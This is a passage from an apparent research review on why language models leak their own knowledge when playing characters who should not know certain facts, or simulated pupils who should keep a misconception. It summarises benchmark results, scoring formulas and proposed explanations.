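| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% | 4.5% | 87.8% |
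| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% | 6.8% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 52.0% | 41.0% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 37.4% | 18.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 24.7% | 18.2% | 30.1% |

Every model had fewer cases in which it neither recognised the limit nor declined, between 2.0 and 21.5 per cent. *CHARM* concludes that in most character hallucination, the model fails to obey a limit it can recognise.

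GPT-5.5 almost always followed the limit on knowledge of modern things but almost never followed the limit on knowledge of modern people. The paper suggests that facts about particular people are harder to suppress than general concepts. But the questions also differ in form. "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" is about the character's own life, and Shakespeare has no sensible answer to it. "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" reads like a quiz question, and the prompt tells the model to select the correct answer. Some of the gap may come from models answering such questions as a quiz instead of in character.

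To find out whether a model was using stored knowledge or guessing, the researchers also asked it the same question while it played Beth Harmon. GPT-5.5 had recognised the limit on the first character's knowledge and still chosen the true fact in 519 cases. In 510 of these, it also answered correctly as Beth Harmon, so it was clearly using stored knowledge.

GPT-4o is different because its overall compliance gap, although the largest, overstates its competence leakage. The model recognised the limit on 588 of the questions about modern people, but chose the true fact on only 60 of them. Since it rarely declined, most of its other answers must have been false. A Shakespeare who says that the president of the local chess club taught Beth Harmon has failed to admit his ignorance, but he has not leaked the true answer.

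When GPT-4o answered the recognition question and then the factual question in the same conversation, it declined 80.6 per cent of the factual questions about modern people, compared with 10.4 per cent when the two were asked in separate conversations. The paper cautions that the model may only have been staying consistent with its own "no" to the recognition question.

The same pattern appears when no one is playing a role. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone lacks a piece of information. In one, a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. In the updated results, GPT-5 correctly judged whether the person knew the hidden fact 98.5 per cent of the time, but correctly predicted what the person would do next, such as pay or report the mould, only 64.4 per cent of the time.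 When told what the person did and asked if this was reasonable, it was right 40.0 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two options. Reminding models of their own answer about what the person knew also helped, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the next action from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent.

### One scene in two versions

In all these tests, the model got the hidden fact mainly from its training or from the question. Zhang's paired scenes instead test facts that the software puts into the prompt, along with a statement that the character cannot access them.

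In one scene, the model plays Mira Sen, an invented volunteer in a coastal town. In the prompt, Alex says "The glove is in the church", with a note that Mira cannot hear this. A companion then asks Mira what she has learned about the item and its location. In a second version of the scene, Alex says instead that the broom is in the stairwell. Qwen3.5-9B, speaking as Mira, replied "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church" in the first version and reported that the broom was in the stairwell in the second.

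The score for a reply is

*D* = *I*(target) − *I*(foil).

The target is the hidden fact in the reply's own scene, and the foil is the hidden fact in the twin. Each *I* is 1 if the reply names the object or the place in question, and 0 if it names neither. Net use is the average of *D* over many replies, in percentage points. Suppose that a model gives these four replies:

| Hidden fact in the scene | Reply | Target | Foil | *D* |
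|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glove, church | "The glove's in the church." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Glove, church | "I couldn't hear them." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broom, stairwell | "Something about a broom." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Broom, stairwell | "No idea. Try the church?" | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Half of the replies mention their own scene's fact, but net use is only (1 + 0 + 1 − 1)/4, or 25 points. This model sometimes names a place by chance, as in the last reply, and the formula subtracts such guesses. A character who only guessed would name the target and the foil equally often, so its net use would average zero.

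A model could also score zero by having its characters never tell anyone anything. As a control, Zhang changed the record so that Mira could hear Alex, and counted how often she then passed the fact on. This rate, called *permitted use*, should be high.

Two further probes use separate model calls. In the state probe, the model reads the same scene and answers, outside the role, whether the character could perceive the event. Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered that Mira had not heard Alex. In the translation probe, used for foreign speech, the model translates the sentence, because a model that cannot read Spanish cannot leak a Spanish sentence's meaning.

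A program scores the replies by searching for 12 objects, 12 places and their synonyms. In 773 of 782 cases, two human annotators agreed with the program on whether the reply used the target.

### Speech the character could not follow

Zhang's first study tested 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on characters from a role-playing game. In 288 scenes, the characters were present when someone spoke either in a language they did not know or in English they could not hear.

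Net use was 66.7 points for speech the character could not understand and 72.2 points for speech it could not hear. Every model scored above 45 points in both conditions. When meaningless noise replaced the speech, characters named the target in 0.3 per cent of replies, so they were taking the fact from the speech.

The two averages do not show which limit models follow more closely, because the prompts stated the limits differently. For foreign speech, the prompt only listed the languages the character knew, while for unheard speech it said that the character could not hear. When Zhang stated both limits in the same way, unheard speech leaked 27.1 points more than speech the character did not understand. Stating explicitly that the character did not speak the language lowered net use by 32.7 points, but six of the 11 models still scored between 39 and 69.

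Characters' net use of the hidden fact was highest, at 81.7 points, when the companion asked what was said. It was still 52.7 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next, so a game cannot prevent leaks by relying on players not to ask about the secret.

Misreading the scene explains little of this. On foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered the state probe correctly for at least 87 per cent of scenes, yet net use of the hidden facts in correctly read scenes was 68.4 points. Characters sometimes contradict themselves within one reply. One said "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying", and then also mentioned the parking lot. On unheard speech, Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano correctly identified the character's limit in only 34 and 54 per cent of scenes respectively, so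 some of their leaks may come from misreading the scene.

Larger models were no less likely to use hidden facts. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use for foreign speech rose from 13.9 points in the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 82.7 in the 9-billion-parameter model. The smallest models may leak less because they understand less of what they read.

### Hidden actions, private messages and searches

The second study added two more ways of hiding a fact. Someone puts an object away where the character cannot see it, or sends a private message that the character cannot read. Zhang used newly invented characters for the final test, so the models could not know anything about them from training.

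Net use across the 11 models was 74.7 points for unheard speech, 72.0 for private messages, 60.6 for hidden actions and 35.6 for speech in an unknown language. The models had quite different weaknesses. Gemma-4-12B's net use was 79 points for private messages but 24 for hidden actions, so results for one channel poorly predict results for the others.

Zhang also tested four of the models on what characters do, by having the character choose between two places to search. When the hidden fact put the object in place A instead of place B, the share of characters choosing A rose by 49 to 63 percentage points, depending on the channel. A character can therefore act on a secret without mentioning it, and a check of the dialogue alone would miss the leak.

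The effect also lasts. After four exchanges about other things, with the hidden event still in the conversation history, net use was between 51 and 71 points.

### Proprietary models and a change of layout

Zhang then ran six proprietary models and the large open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table's two left columns give net use in the first study. The other two cover unheard speech in the second study's prompt, one for the prompt as written and one for the prompt after Zhang replaced four of its features with those of the first study.

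| Model | Unknown language | Unheard speech | Second study's prompt | Four features replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |

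Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked in the first study, yet they still passed on about 99 per cent of the facts the character was allowed to know. The companion always asked these models what was said, a question on which the 11 open-weight models had averaged 82 and 87 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did even worse (35.8 points) when the prompt said explicitly that the character had not understood the speech. When it reasoned more before each reply, its net use for unknown languages fell from 26.0 to 3.0.

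The columns on the right come from an experiment on Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model. It had leaked unheard speech at 51 points in the first study but at only 4 in the second, although the character's limit was the same. To find out why, Zhang took the second study's prompt and replaced one feature at a time with its counterpart from the first study: the system prompt, the character sheet, the layout of the scene record, and the wording of the question.

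Changing the layout of the scene record alone raised Gemma-4-31B's net use from zero to about 60 points, and from zero to 96 on a new set of scenes. On the new scenes, the layout had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B, but a different character sheet raised its net use from 6 to 72 points. In both cases the prompt still said that the character could not hear. Changing all four features made two of the proprietary models leak too.

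A character that shows no leaks in testing may thus start to leak after the developer tidies up the prompt's format. Four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point after the format changes, but the experiment covers only a few of the formats that a game might use.

### From template scenes to whole stories

Zhang's scenes are short, follow templates and contain a single hidden fact, so they are useful for identifying a cause but much less so for estimating how often characters would leak hidden facts in a real game. The rate could be lower, because a secret would be one detail among many and a player might never ask about it. It could also be higher, because in a long story the model may have to work out who was in the room three chapters ago, whereas the template states next to the event whether the character perceived it. The scoring program would also miss subtler leaks, such as a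 character who becomes suspicious of Alex for no visible reason but never names the glove.

*Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels, each put to a character at a given point in the plot. When the character could not know the answer, a model with no extra material correctly refused 38.2 per cent of the time. This fell to 10.0 per cent when an ordinary search system supplied passages from anywhere in the book. On questions the character could answer, the passages raised accuracy from 36.4 to 63.8 per cent. A designer who adds such a system to improve a character's memory may also give the character facts that only others in the story know.

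These questions are still asked in isolation. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, tested whole interactive stories based on 100 films, with one model as narrator and another as a player who tries to upset the plot. After 20 turns, the best narrator, GPT-5.2, had avoided every conflict in only 42 per cent of the stories. Conflicts include broken plot rules and ignored player actions as well as contradicted facts, so the figure is not a rate of leakage. But it suggests that one reply without a conflict is weak evidence of how a model will perform by the twentieth. Running a whole story in two versions that differ in one secret would measure leakage over that length, but the character would have to see the same things in both, which is difficult to ensure once a player can change the plot.

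## Misconceptions that disappear when a teacher objects

Zhang's paired scenes change one hidden fact and keep everything else the same. Do and colleagues use a similar design for simulated pupils, but vary what the teacher says about a wrong answer. They test *misconception faithfulness*, meaning that the pupil keeps his wrong rule until feedback addresses that rule, and then gives it up.

Giving the expected wrong answer once is easier, and the strongest models now do it well. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) tested 13 models on 60 questions about short Python programs, two for each of 30 known misconceptions. One program checks that a list is not empty and that its first item is 1. If the list is empty, Python stops after the first check, but a beginner who thinks it always makes both checks would expect an error message. Yeltekin told the models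 to answer as someone with the misconception. Claude Opus 5 chose the beginner's answer for 96.7 per cent of the questions and GPT-5.6 Sol for 95.0 per cent. Qwen3-coder, a model specialised in programming, did so for only 45.0 per cent, against 86.7 per cent for the general Qwen3 model of the same size. Qwen3-coder's written reasoning started from the misconception but then switched to solving the question correctly. Nobody objected to any of the models' answers, so the experiment can't show whether they would keep simulating the misconceptions after a teacher corrected them.

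Stubbornness alone doesn't make a simulated pupil faithful either. If the pupil says that 182 − 125 is 63 whatever the teacher does, a trainee who explains borrowing well gets the same reply as one who explains it badly. Raphael's designers want a pupil who does not learn, so this test is meant for simulators whose pupils can be taught.

### Three ways to object

The model receives a problem and a wrong answer, and the prompt says that it is a student who believes the answer is correct. The teacher then comments on the answer and asks, "So what do you think the answer is?" For the pupil who gets 63, the comments could be:

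- **Targeted:** "In the ones column you took 2 away from 5. Look again at which number we are taking away."
- **Misaligned:** "When you borrow a ten, remember that the 8 becomes a 7."
- **Generic:** "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

The misaligned comment suits a pupil who borrows but forgets to reduce the tens, and so answers 67. Generic feedback always has the wording above. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote the targeted and misaligned comments from the same instructions, with only the misconception changed. The instructions prohibited revealing the right answer.

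Misaligned feedback can still help because it deals with the same topic. The example reminds the pupil that borrowing exists, and a real child might sometimes work out 57 from that, so a faithful simulator need not ignore such feedback every time.

### The Selective Flip Score

Do and colleagues count a reply as a *flip* if it ends with the correct answer. With *F*ₜ, *F*ₘ and *F*ɢ as the shares of replies that flip after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the Selective Flip Score is

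SFS = *F*ₜ − (*F*ₘ + *F*ɢ)/2.

The score runs from −1 to 1. A pupil who flips 80 per cent of the time after targeted feedback and 10 per cent of the time otherwise scores 0.70. Pupils who never flip and pupils who always flip both score 0, so the score means little without the three rates.

The researchers drew about 1,000 problems from each of two collections. The first, Malrule, pairs mathematics problems with wrong answers that follow from documented wrong rules. The second has real multiple-choice questions from Eedi, labelled with the misconceptions behind the wrong options. The table gives flip rates on Malrule and scores on both collections, all with the basic prompt.

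| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS, Malrule | SFS, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-80B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
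| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

For Llama-3.3-70B on Malrule, the calculation is 0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73)/2 = 0.91 − 0.81 = 0.10. Even this low score flatters the model. The formula can also be written as

SFS = (*F*ₜ − *F*ₘ) + ½(*F*ₘ − *F*ɢ).

The first difference measures the effect of matching the feedback to the misconception, and the second measures the effect of including any detail at all. For Llama-3.3-70B, they are 0.02 and 0.08, so most of its score comes from flipping more often when the teacher says something specific, whether or not it is relevant.

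A second prompt, which the researchers call reflective, also told the model to consider whether the feedback related to its approach to the problem. With this prompt, both Llama models scored 0.14 on Malrule, the highest score in any of the 28 combinations of model, collection and prompt. The gain came mainly from fewer flips after generic feedback. After misaligned feedback, Llama-3.3-70B flipped as often as before.

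For the other five models, the flip rates in the generic column almost guarantee a score near zero. A model that flips 93 per cent of the time after both misaligned and generic feedback can score at most 0.07, even if targeted feedback always works. The 93 per cent is more striking than the low score, because in generic feedback the teacher says only that the answer is wrong.

All seven models are open-weight. Zhang found that most proprietary models used hidden facts far less than open ones did, so the newest proprietary models may not flip as often.

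### Why Do and colleagues call it re-solving

GPT-OSS-120B also sorted the replies into six kinds, which the table illustrates for 182 − 125.

| Kind of reply | What the pupil does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flip | Gives the right answer and engages with the feedback or explains the correction | "Oh, 2 is too small, so I need a ten. 57." |
| Sycophantic flip | Gives the right answer without engaging | "You're right, it's 57." |
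| Different wrong answer | Moves to another wrong answer | "Is it 67, then?" |
| Constructive pushback | Keeps the answer and argues or asks | "But 5 take away 2 is 3. What's wrong with that?" |
| Passive maintenance | Keeps the answer without engaging | "OK, but I still get 63." |
| Confusion | Gives no clear answer | "Now I don't know." |

Do and colleagues want a simulated student to respond to misaligned or generic feedback with pushback, passive maintenance of the misconception, or confusion. They do not include switching to a different wrong answer, although a child who has just heard "try again" might well do that. This omission does not affect the Selective Flip Score, which counts only moves to the right answer.

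Few of the pupils' flips were sycophantic, meaning that the model simply gave in to agree with its user. Most replies from the stronger models were correct flips with a sensible explanation, whatever the feedback. Agreement could not have produced them, because a teacher who says "that's not the right answer" has not offered another answer to agree with, so the model has to work out 57 itself. Do and colleagues call this re-solving, in which the objection prompts the model to answer from its own knowledge. The models that flipped most after generic feedback also had the lowest scores.

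One example shows the model using its own knowledge rather than the teacher's feedback. A pupil has answered 13 to |*x* + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value is never negative. In the misaligned version, the teacher says only that the bars enclose the whole expression, so the pupil can't deal with *x* and the 1 separately. Qwen3-80B-Thinking, playing the pupil, replied that it had forgotten that absolute values can't be negative, which the teacher had not mentioned.

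There is strong evidence that the models re-solve the problem, but weaker evidence that the objection makes them do so. In all three conditions, the teacher finds fault with the answer and then asks for it again. Do and colleagues did not test a teacher who says "thank you" and repeats the question. If models also switched to 57 in that case, being asked twice would be enough to explain the switch, and "sycophantic" would be the wrong word for it.

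### What the model could be faithful to

A more serious objection is that the prompt gave the model the wrong answer, 63, but not the rule that produced it. A pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 63, but so does one who misreads 182 as 188 and makes no other mistake. When told to "try again", the pupil who misread should get 57. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) treats this as a general problem and generates different lines of reasoning that end in the same wrong answer.

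A model that changes its answer after generic feedback has not broken any rule in its prompt. It was only supposed to believe that its answer was right, and people often drop such a belief when a teacher contradicts them. To distinguish targeted feedback from misaligned feedback, the model would first have to infer the misconception.

Strong models can often identify a misconception from a single wrong answer. On Yeltekin's programming questions, GPT-5.6 Sol described the right one in 91.7 per cent of cases, and even Qwen2.5-7B did so in 55.0 per cent. Do and colleagues also ran a version of their test that partly answers the objection. Before any feedback, the model had to explain in one sentence why it had chosen the wrong answer, and this explanation stayed in the conversation. GPT-4o-mini rated the explanations for coherence and for how well they matched the intended misconception. Several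 models, particularly the stronger ones, did well on both.

These models had now stated a line of reasoning they could stick to, but their Selective Flip Scores stayed about as low as before. After the teacher's comment, they dropped the reasoning and solved the problem. Qwen3-4B gave the weakest explanations, with ratings averaging below 50 per cent. It also gave more confused replies and new wrong answers than in the single-turn test, so having to explain itself first made it less stable.

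This makes it hard to attribute the whole result to the missing misconception. Still, a one-sentence explanation is much less detailed than a full profile such as Raphael's.

Training experiments suggest a similar limit on what a wrong answer can convey. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on linear equations solved with a wrong rule. One rule multiplies only the second term in a bracket, so that 3(*x* + 4) becomes *x* + 12. When the training examples showed every step, the models could learn to reproduce this error in over 90 per cent of the problems it affects. With only the final wrong answers, the figure was below 1 per cent, and no misconception reached 30 per cent, even with 1,600 examples. Liu and colleagues argue that a final answer does not show where the error enters the solution. They also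 found that models trained on one misconception began to fail problems it should not affect, unless the training also included correct solutions. They did not test whether the errors survive a teacher's objection, and a large model reading a prompt may infer a rule that a small one cannot learn from answers alone.

### When the misconception is written down

A simulated pupil can drop a misconception even when his profile states it. Raphael's profile gives his rule and says that he does not learn to borrow, yet Xu and colleagues found many replies in which he borrowed or saw his own error. In one exchange, the teacher asked if the pupil would like a hint, and he volunteered that he had been subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. The expected reply was that he thought he was doing it right. Xu and colleagues suggest that, in a conversation, keeping the assigned misconception conflicts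 with the need to respond to the teacher.

In *AdaTutor*, Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026) built a simulated student, partly in response to the findings of Do and colleagues. The software keeps a separate record of what the student knows and wrongly believes, and updates it after the tutor's feedback and before the student replies. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, these students initially got 4.3 per cent right. After up to five turns of tutoring, they got 8.4 per cent right with a tutor who gave only minimal hints, 7.3 per cent with one who asked them to explain their reasoning, and 66.4 per cent with one who worked through a similar problem.

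A simulator that re-solved the problem at any sign of an error would have done well with all of these tutors. This simulator may even be too resistant to correction, because a minimal hint is meant to point to the relevant idea, such as the meaning of "twice as many", and some real pupils would need no more help. On multiple-choice science questions, hints raised the share of right answers from 14.4 to 41.7 per cent, but repeated attempts also make a lucky guess more likely.

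Ambati and colleagues also checked 180 student replies from tutoring. The record had changed before 31 of them, and a model judge found that the tutor's feedback supported 29 of those changes. Human raters looked at 12 changes and accepted 10. When a reply involved knowledge that the student lacked or had wrong, it matched the record 76.1 per cent of the time, so the model playing the student still departed from the record fairly often.

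These results suggest that models do not necessarily re-solve the problem whenever a tutor responds to an error, but they do not show that the separate record is the reason. The students ran on Qwen2.5-32B, which Do and colleagues did not test, and the tutors never gave deliberately misaligned feedback. A clearer test would run the three kinds of feedback on one model, with and without the record.

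### How often real pupils change their answers

Do and colleagues set no target for a good score, and they report no flip rates for real pupils. People can correct some errors when told only that an answer is wrong. In *Effect of Immediate Feedback and Revision on Psychometric Properties*, people answered open questions from the GRE subject tests for applicants to American graduate schools. A program immediately told them whether each answer was correct and let them revise it, and they corrected many of their wrong answers.

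The result is the opposite for vocabulary. *Using Verification Feedback to Correct Errors Made on a Multiple-Choice Test* (Marsh, Lozito and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which people learned the English meanings of Luganda words. Those who saw the right translation corrected their errors, but those who heard only "correct" or "incorrect" did not.

The difference probably depends on what the learner can work out alone. Nobody can work out the meaning of a Luganda word by trying again, but someone who answered carelessly or half remembers the material can improve on a second attempt. A pupil with a stable wrong rule is closer to the vocabulary learner. He will get 63 every time he redoes 182 − 125, unless he also half knows how to borrow. The human rate for generic feedback must therefore depend on how many errors are slips. Malrule's wrong answers come from documented wrong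 rules, so a rate above 0.9 looks far too high for pupils who hold those rules, even without an exact human figure. It is harder to say how often misaligned feedback should work, since it may contain a useful hint.

The lack of human rates also matters for simulators built to train tutors. *StudentSim* measures *guidance responsiveness*, the share of cases in which the simulated student moves to the corrected answer after reading guidance about its error. In chess, GPT-5.4 reached 0.72. *StudentSim* uses this measure because a student who ignores guidance cannot show whether a tutor's intervention worked. But a student who gives in to any correction would get a perfect score on this measure, which corresponds to the targeted rate alone.

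A classroom version of the test seems feasible. *Fostering achievement and motivation with bug-related tutoring feedback in a computer-based training* reports an experiment with 50 fourth-graders who struggled with written subtraction. A computer gave them strategic hints for correcting their errors, without immediately showing the answer. A similar experiment could also give some children a hint meant for a different error and tell others only that they were wrong. The results would then give all three flip rates for the kind of pupil Raphael represents.

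## Why the model's own knowledge enters the role

Some models keep their own knowledge out of a role. GPT-6 Sol could translate nearly all the overheard foreign speech in Zhang's scenes, yet its characters almost never passed any of it on. An explanation of competence leakage therefore has to cover why it occurs in some models and not in others. Researchers have suggested several causes, which can operate together.

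### Knowledge that a prompt cannot remove

Yuan and colleagues trace the problem to what they call *prior-knowledge entanglement*. Spelled out, the argument is:

- A prompt changes the text that a model receives, but not its parameters.
- A model that can borrow in subtraction can therefore still do so while playing a child who can't.
- The model works out the child's words with the same parameters, so its expert knowledge shapes them even when the prompt asks for a novice.

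Few people would dispute the first two steps. The third is a claim about what happens inside the model, and Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested something close to it in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They trained probes, simple classifiers that use the numbers a model computes while processing a statement to estimate whether the model represents it as true. They then had Llama-3.3-70B play 15 characters from the past and tested beliefs that each character would have held but that are false today. One of Darwin's is that a "luminiferous aether" carries light.

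With only a system prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time, but the probe readings changed little. Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 300 in-character answers per persona. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. The role did have some effect, since these beliefs scored somewhat higher than similar falsehoods that the character would have rejected.

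The researchers also inserted such a belief as the model's own reply and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned model stood by the character's false beliefs 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.9 per cent for statements that the character would have accepted and that are still true. The model often took the claim back while still speaking as the character, much like the simulated pupil who gives up 63 but still sounds like a child.

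These results support the argument, but the probes may respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than to what the model treats as true. A statement's score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (*r* = 0.21). Results for a belief about light also may not apply to a skill like subtraction.

The reasoning that models write before answering is further evidence, although it may not fully record how they reach an answer. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Claude Sonnet 4 had to reason like a seventh-grader who gets 4 for a problem whose answer is 10. It worked out 10, then added a step to force the answer to 4.

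*Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?* (Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models followed a similar order when writing wrong options for multiple-choice questions. The models typically solved the problem first, then described a misconception and worked out the answer it would produce. To simplify (6 + 9*m*)/3, for example, a model first finds 2 + 3*m*, then describes a pupil who divides only the 6 and gets 2 + 9*m*.

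When Zengaffinen and colleagues supplied the correct solution in the prompt, the match with human-written wrong options improved by 8 per cent. Most failures came from not finding the right answer or from choosing badly among the candidates. Expert knowledge can evidently help a model make a realistic error, because it shows where a pupil might depart from the correct solution. However, these models were writing as test designers and did not have to hide their knowledge.

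Entanglement explains why any capable model could leak its own knowledge into a role, but not why DeepSeek-V4-Pro told the companion what the mechanics had said while GPT-6 Sol, which understood them about equally well, did not.

### Training to be right and helpful

Developers train models to give correct and helpful answers, and Yuan and colleagues add that mainstream models learn to correct themselves. Raphael's role requires answers that this training discourages. On this account, the model's own knowledge leaks into the role when its training influences the answer more than the instruction in the prompt does.

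Different training can reduce the problem, as we would expect if ordinary training caused it. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, point out that research on reasoning mostly tries to make models more correct. They instead trained models on constructed examples of wrong reasoning, and the models became better at giving the wrong answer that a particular misconception produces. Do and colleagues raised one small model's Selective Flip Score by 0.56 by training it on replies, written by GPT-4o-mini, in which the pupil gives up a misconception only when the feedback addresses it. Neither result shows that ordinary training caused the problem, because practice can also improve a skill that nothing had suppressed.

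Training for correctness doesn't stop models from making errors on request. In *Simulating Students’ Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), experts compared errors by models and students without knowing which were which (*N* = 401), and the two kinds were functionally indistinguishable. Yeltekin's strongest models also gave the beginner's answer at least 95 per cent of the time. The pull towards correctness may matter more once a teacher objects, when the right answer is also the cooperative one.

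Helpfulness might explain some of the leaks in games too. If a companion asks what the mechanics said, repeating the hidden sentence is the most useful reply. However, most of the proprietary models in Zhang's study, which are also trained to be helpful, kept the secret. Their training may have included more practice in following such limits, but Zhang's results can't show this. A more direct test would be to run the same scenes on one model before and after its training as an assistant.

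### Writing from the author's position

Zhang suggests that one cause is the fiction in models' training data, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports what a character failed to notice. A model trained on such text may therefore continue a full scene description from the author's position and write the character's next line using facts that only the author should know.

If this is right, a model that openly writes as the author should leak about as much of its own knowledge as one that plays the character. Zhang gave the 11 open-weight models the same scenes with different instructions, and the companion always asked what was said.

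| The model writes as | Net use, unknown language | Net use, unheard speech | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character | 82 | 87 | 88% |
| The scene's author, supplying the character's line | 76 | 81 | 84% |
| A narrator describing the scene | 95 | 97 | 98% |

The narrator's figures show that the models had the information available. They don't count as leaks, because a narrator may say what was in the Spanish sentence. The relevant comparison is between the character and the author, who leaked only 6 points less.

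This fits the explanation, but so would any cause that affects both tasks. For example, the prompt contains a question and its answer a few lines apart, so a model that tends to answer questions from the prompt would leak in both tasks, even if it had never been trained on a novel. Zhang measured only what the models wrote, not their internal representations.

The comparison to fiction also has a problem. A competent novelist knows where the mirror is and still doesn't let a character who speaks no Spanish reveal it. Many plots depend on this kind of control. The comparison explains the leak only if the model takes on the author's knowledge without the author's control over it.

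Another of Zhang's results also fits the explanation poorly. When the scene description said in prose that the character could not hear, instead of marking this with a data field, net use fell by 25.8 points. If resemblance to fiction caused the leak, prose might have made it worse. But the sentence may also have made the limit more noticeable, which could have outweighed any such effect.

The explanation hardly applies to simulated pupils taking a test. A multiple-choice algebra question has no narrator, and models playing a struggling student still answered it correctly.

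### Limits that the prompt leaves open

A model can't follow a limit it hasn't been given. A prompt for "a typical fifth-grader" doesn't specify which of many possible questions the student would miss, so the model may fill the gap with its own ability. Yuan and colleagues therefore ask designers to specify the learner in writing.

Stating the limit greatly reduces net use in some models. Gemma-4-31B's net use was 45.7 points when the record only listed the languages the character spoke, but fell to 3.1 when the record also marked the sentence as not understood. Zhang also tried a system prompt telling models to preserve the knowledge boundaries visible in the scene. This roughly halved net use for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, but Qwen3.5-9B stayed at about 84 points with either prompt. Adding a rule to the role-play prompt that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand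 lowered the average by about 20 points. It also lowered permitted use by 9 points, so some characters became reluctant to repeat things they had heard clearly.

Do and colleagues reject this explanation for their own result because their reflective prompt hardly improved the score. But neither prompt named the misconception, so the experiment didn't test how a full description of the wrong rule would affect the score.

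The evidence from Raphael is better, because his profile states the rule in full and Xu and colleagues still found many violations. Most of Zhang's models could also state correctly that a character had not heard a speech, but then had the character repeat it. A vague prompt therefore explains some leaks but not these. No designer can anticipate everything a teacher might ask in a long lesson, so even a carefully written profile will have some gaps.

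### When people know too much

Zhang borrows the term "curse of knowledge" from research on people. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, Birch and Bloom (2007) told adults about a girl who puts her violin in one box and leaves the room. Her sister then moves it to another. Participants estimated how likely the girl was to look in each box when she returned. Those who knew where the violin was gave that box a higher probability, provided the girl had a plausible reason to look there. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the experiment in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* and estimated a considerably smaller effect.

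The human error is one of judgement, since people overestimate how much someone else is likely to know. Zhang's models mostly answered correctly when asked separately what the character would know, but still had the character use the secret. The errors also differ in size. Birch and Bloom's participants adjusted their probabilities somewhat, whereas many of the open-weight models had characters announce the hidden fact in most of their replies.

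Pretending is a closer human counterpart to role-play. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship (the ships' locations) or Hangman (the word) and asked them to play as if they had not seen it. The pretenders needed about as many guesses as genuine players. They also reproduced subtler patterns, such as how uncertainty affects decision time, and other people could not tell that they were pretending.

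So someone can know a secret and still convincingly pretend not to. But these adults only had to imagine themselves without one fact, in a game with few possible moves. A model playing Raphael has to reason like someone else and keep doing so while a teacher questions him. An adult actor might find that hard too. A fair comparison would have people play Raphael from the same profile and answer the same questions.

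### Are stronger models better at staying in character?

The studies seem to disagree about whether more capable models leak less and whether longer reasoning helps.

| Study | What the model had to do | Effect of a stronger model | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balog and Bakken | Make the errors of a group of real pupils | Less like the pupils | – |
| Do and colleagues | Keep a wrong answer until the feedback fits | More changes to the right answer | Almost none |
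| Xu and colleagues | Obey a written profile | Generally fewer violations | Slightly better on isolated questions, worse with a conversation |
| Zhang | Hold back a fact in the prompt | More leaks with size among small models, few in most proprietary ones | Large gains in two models, little in most others |
| Zengaffinen and colleagues | Write plausible wrong options | – | Better match with human-written options |

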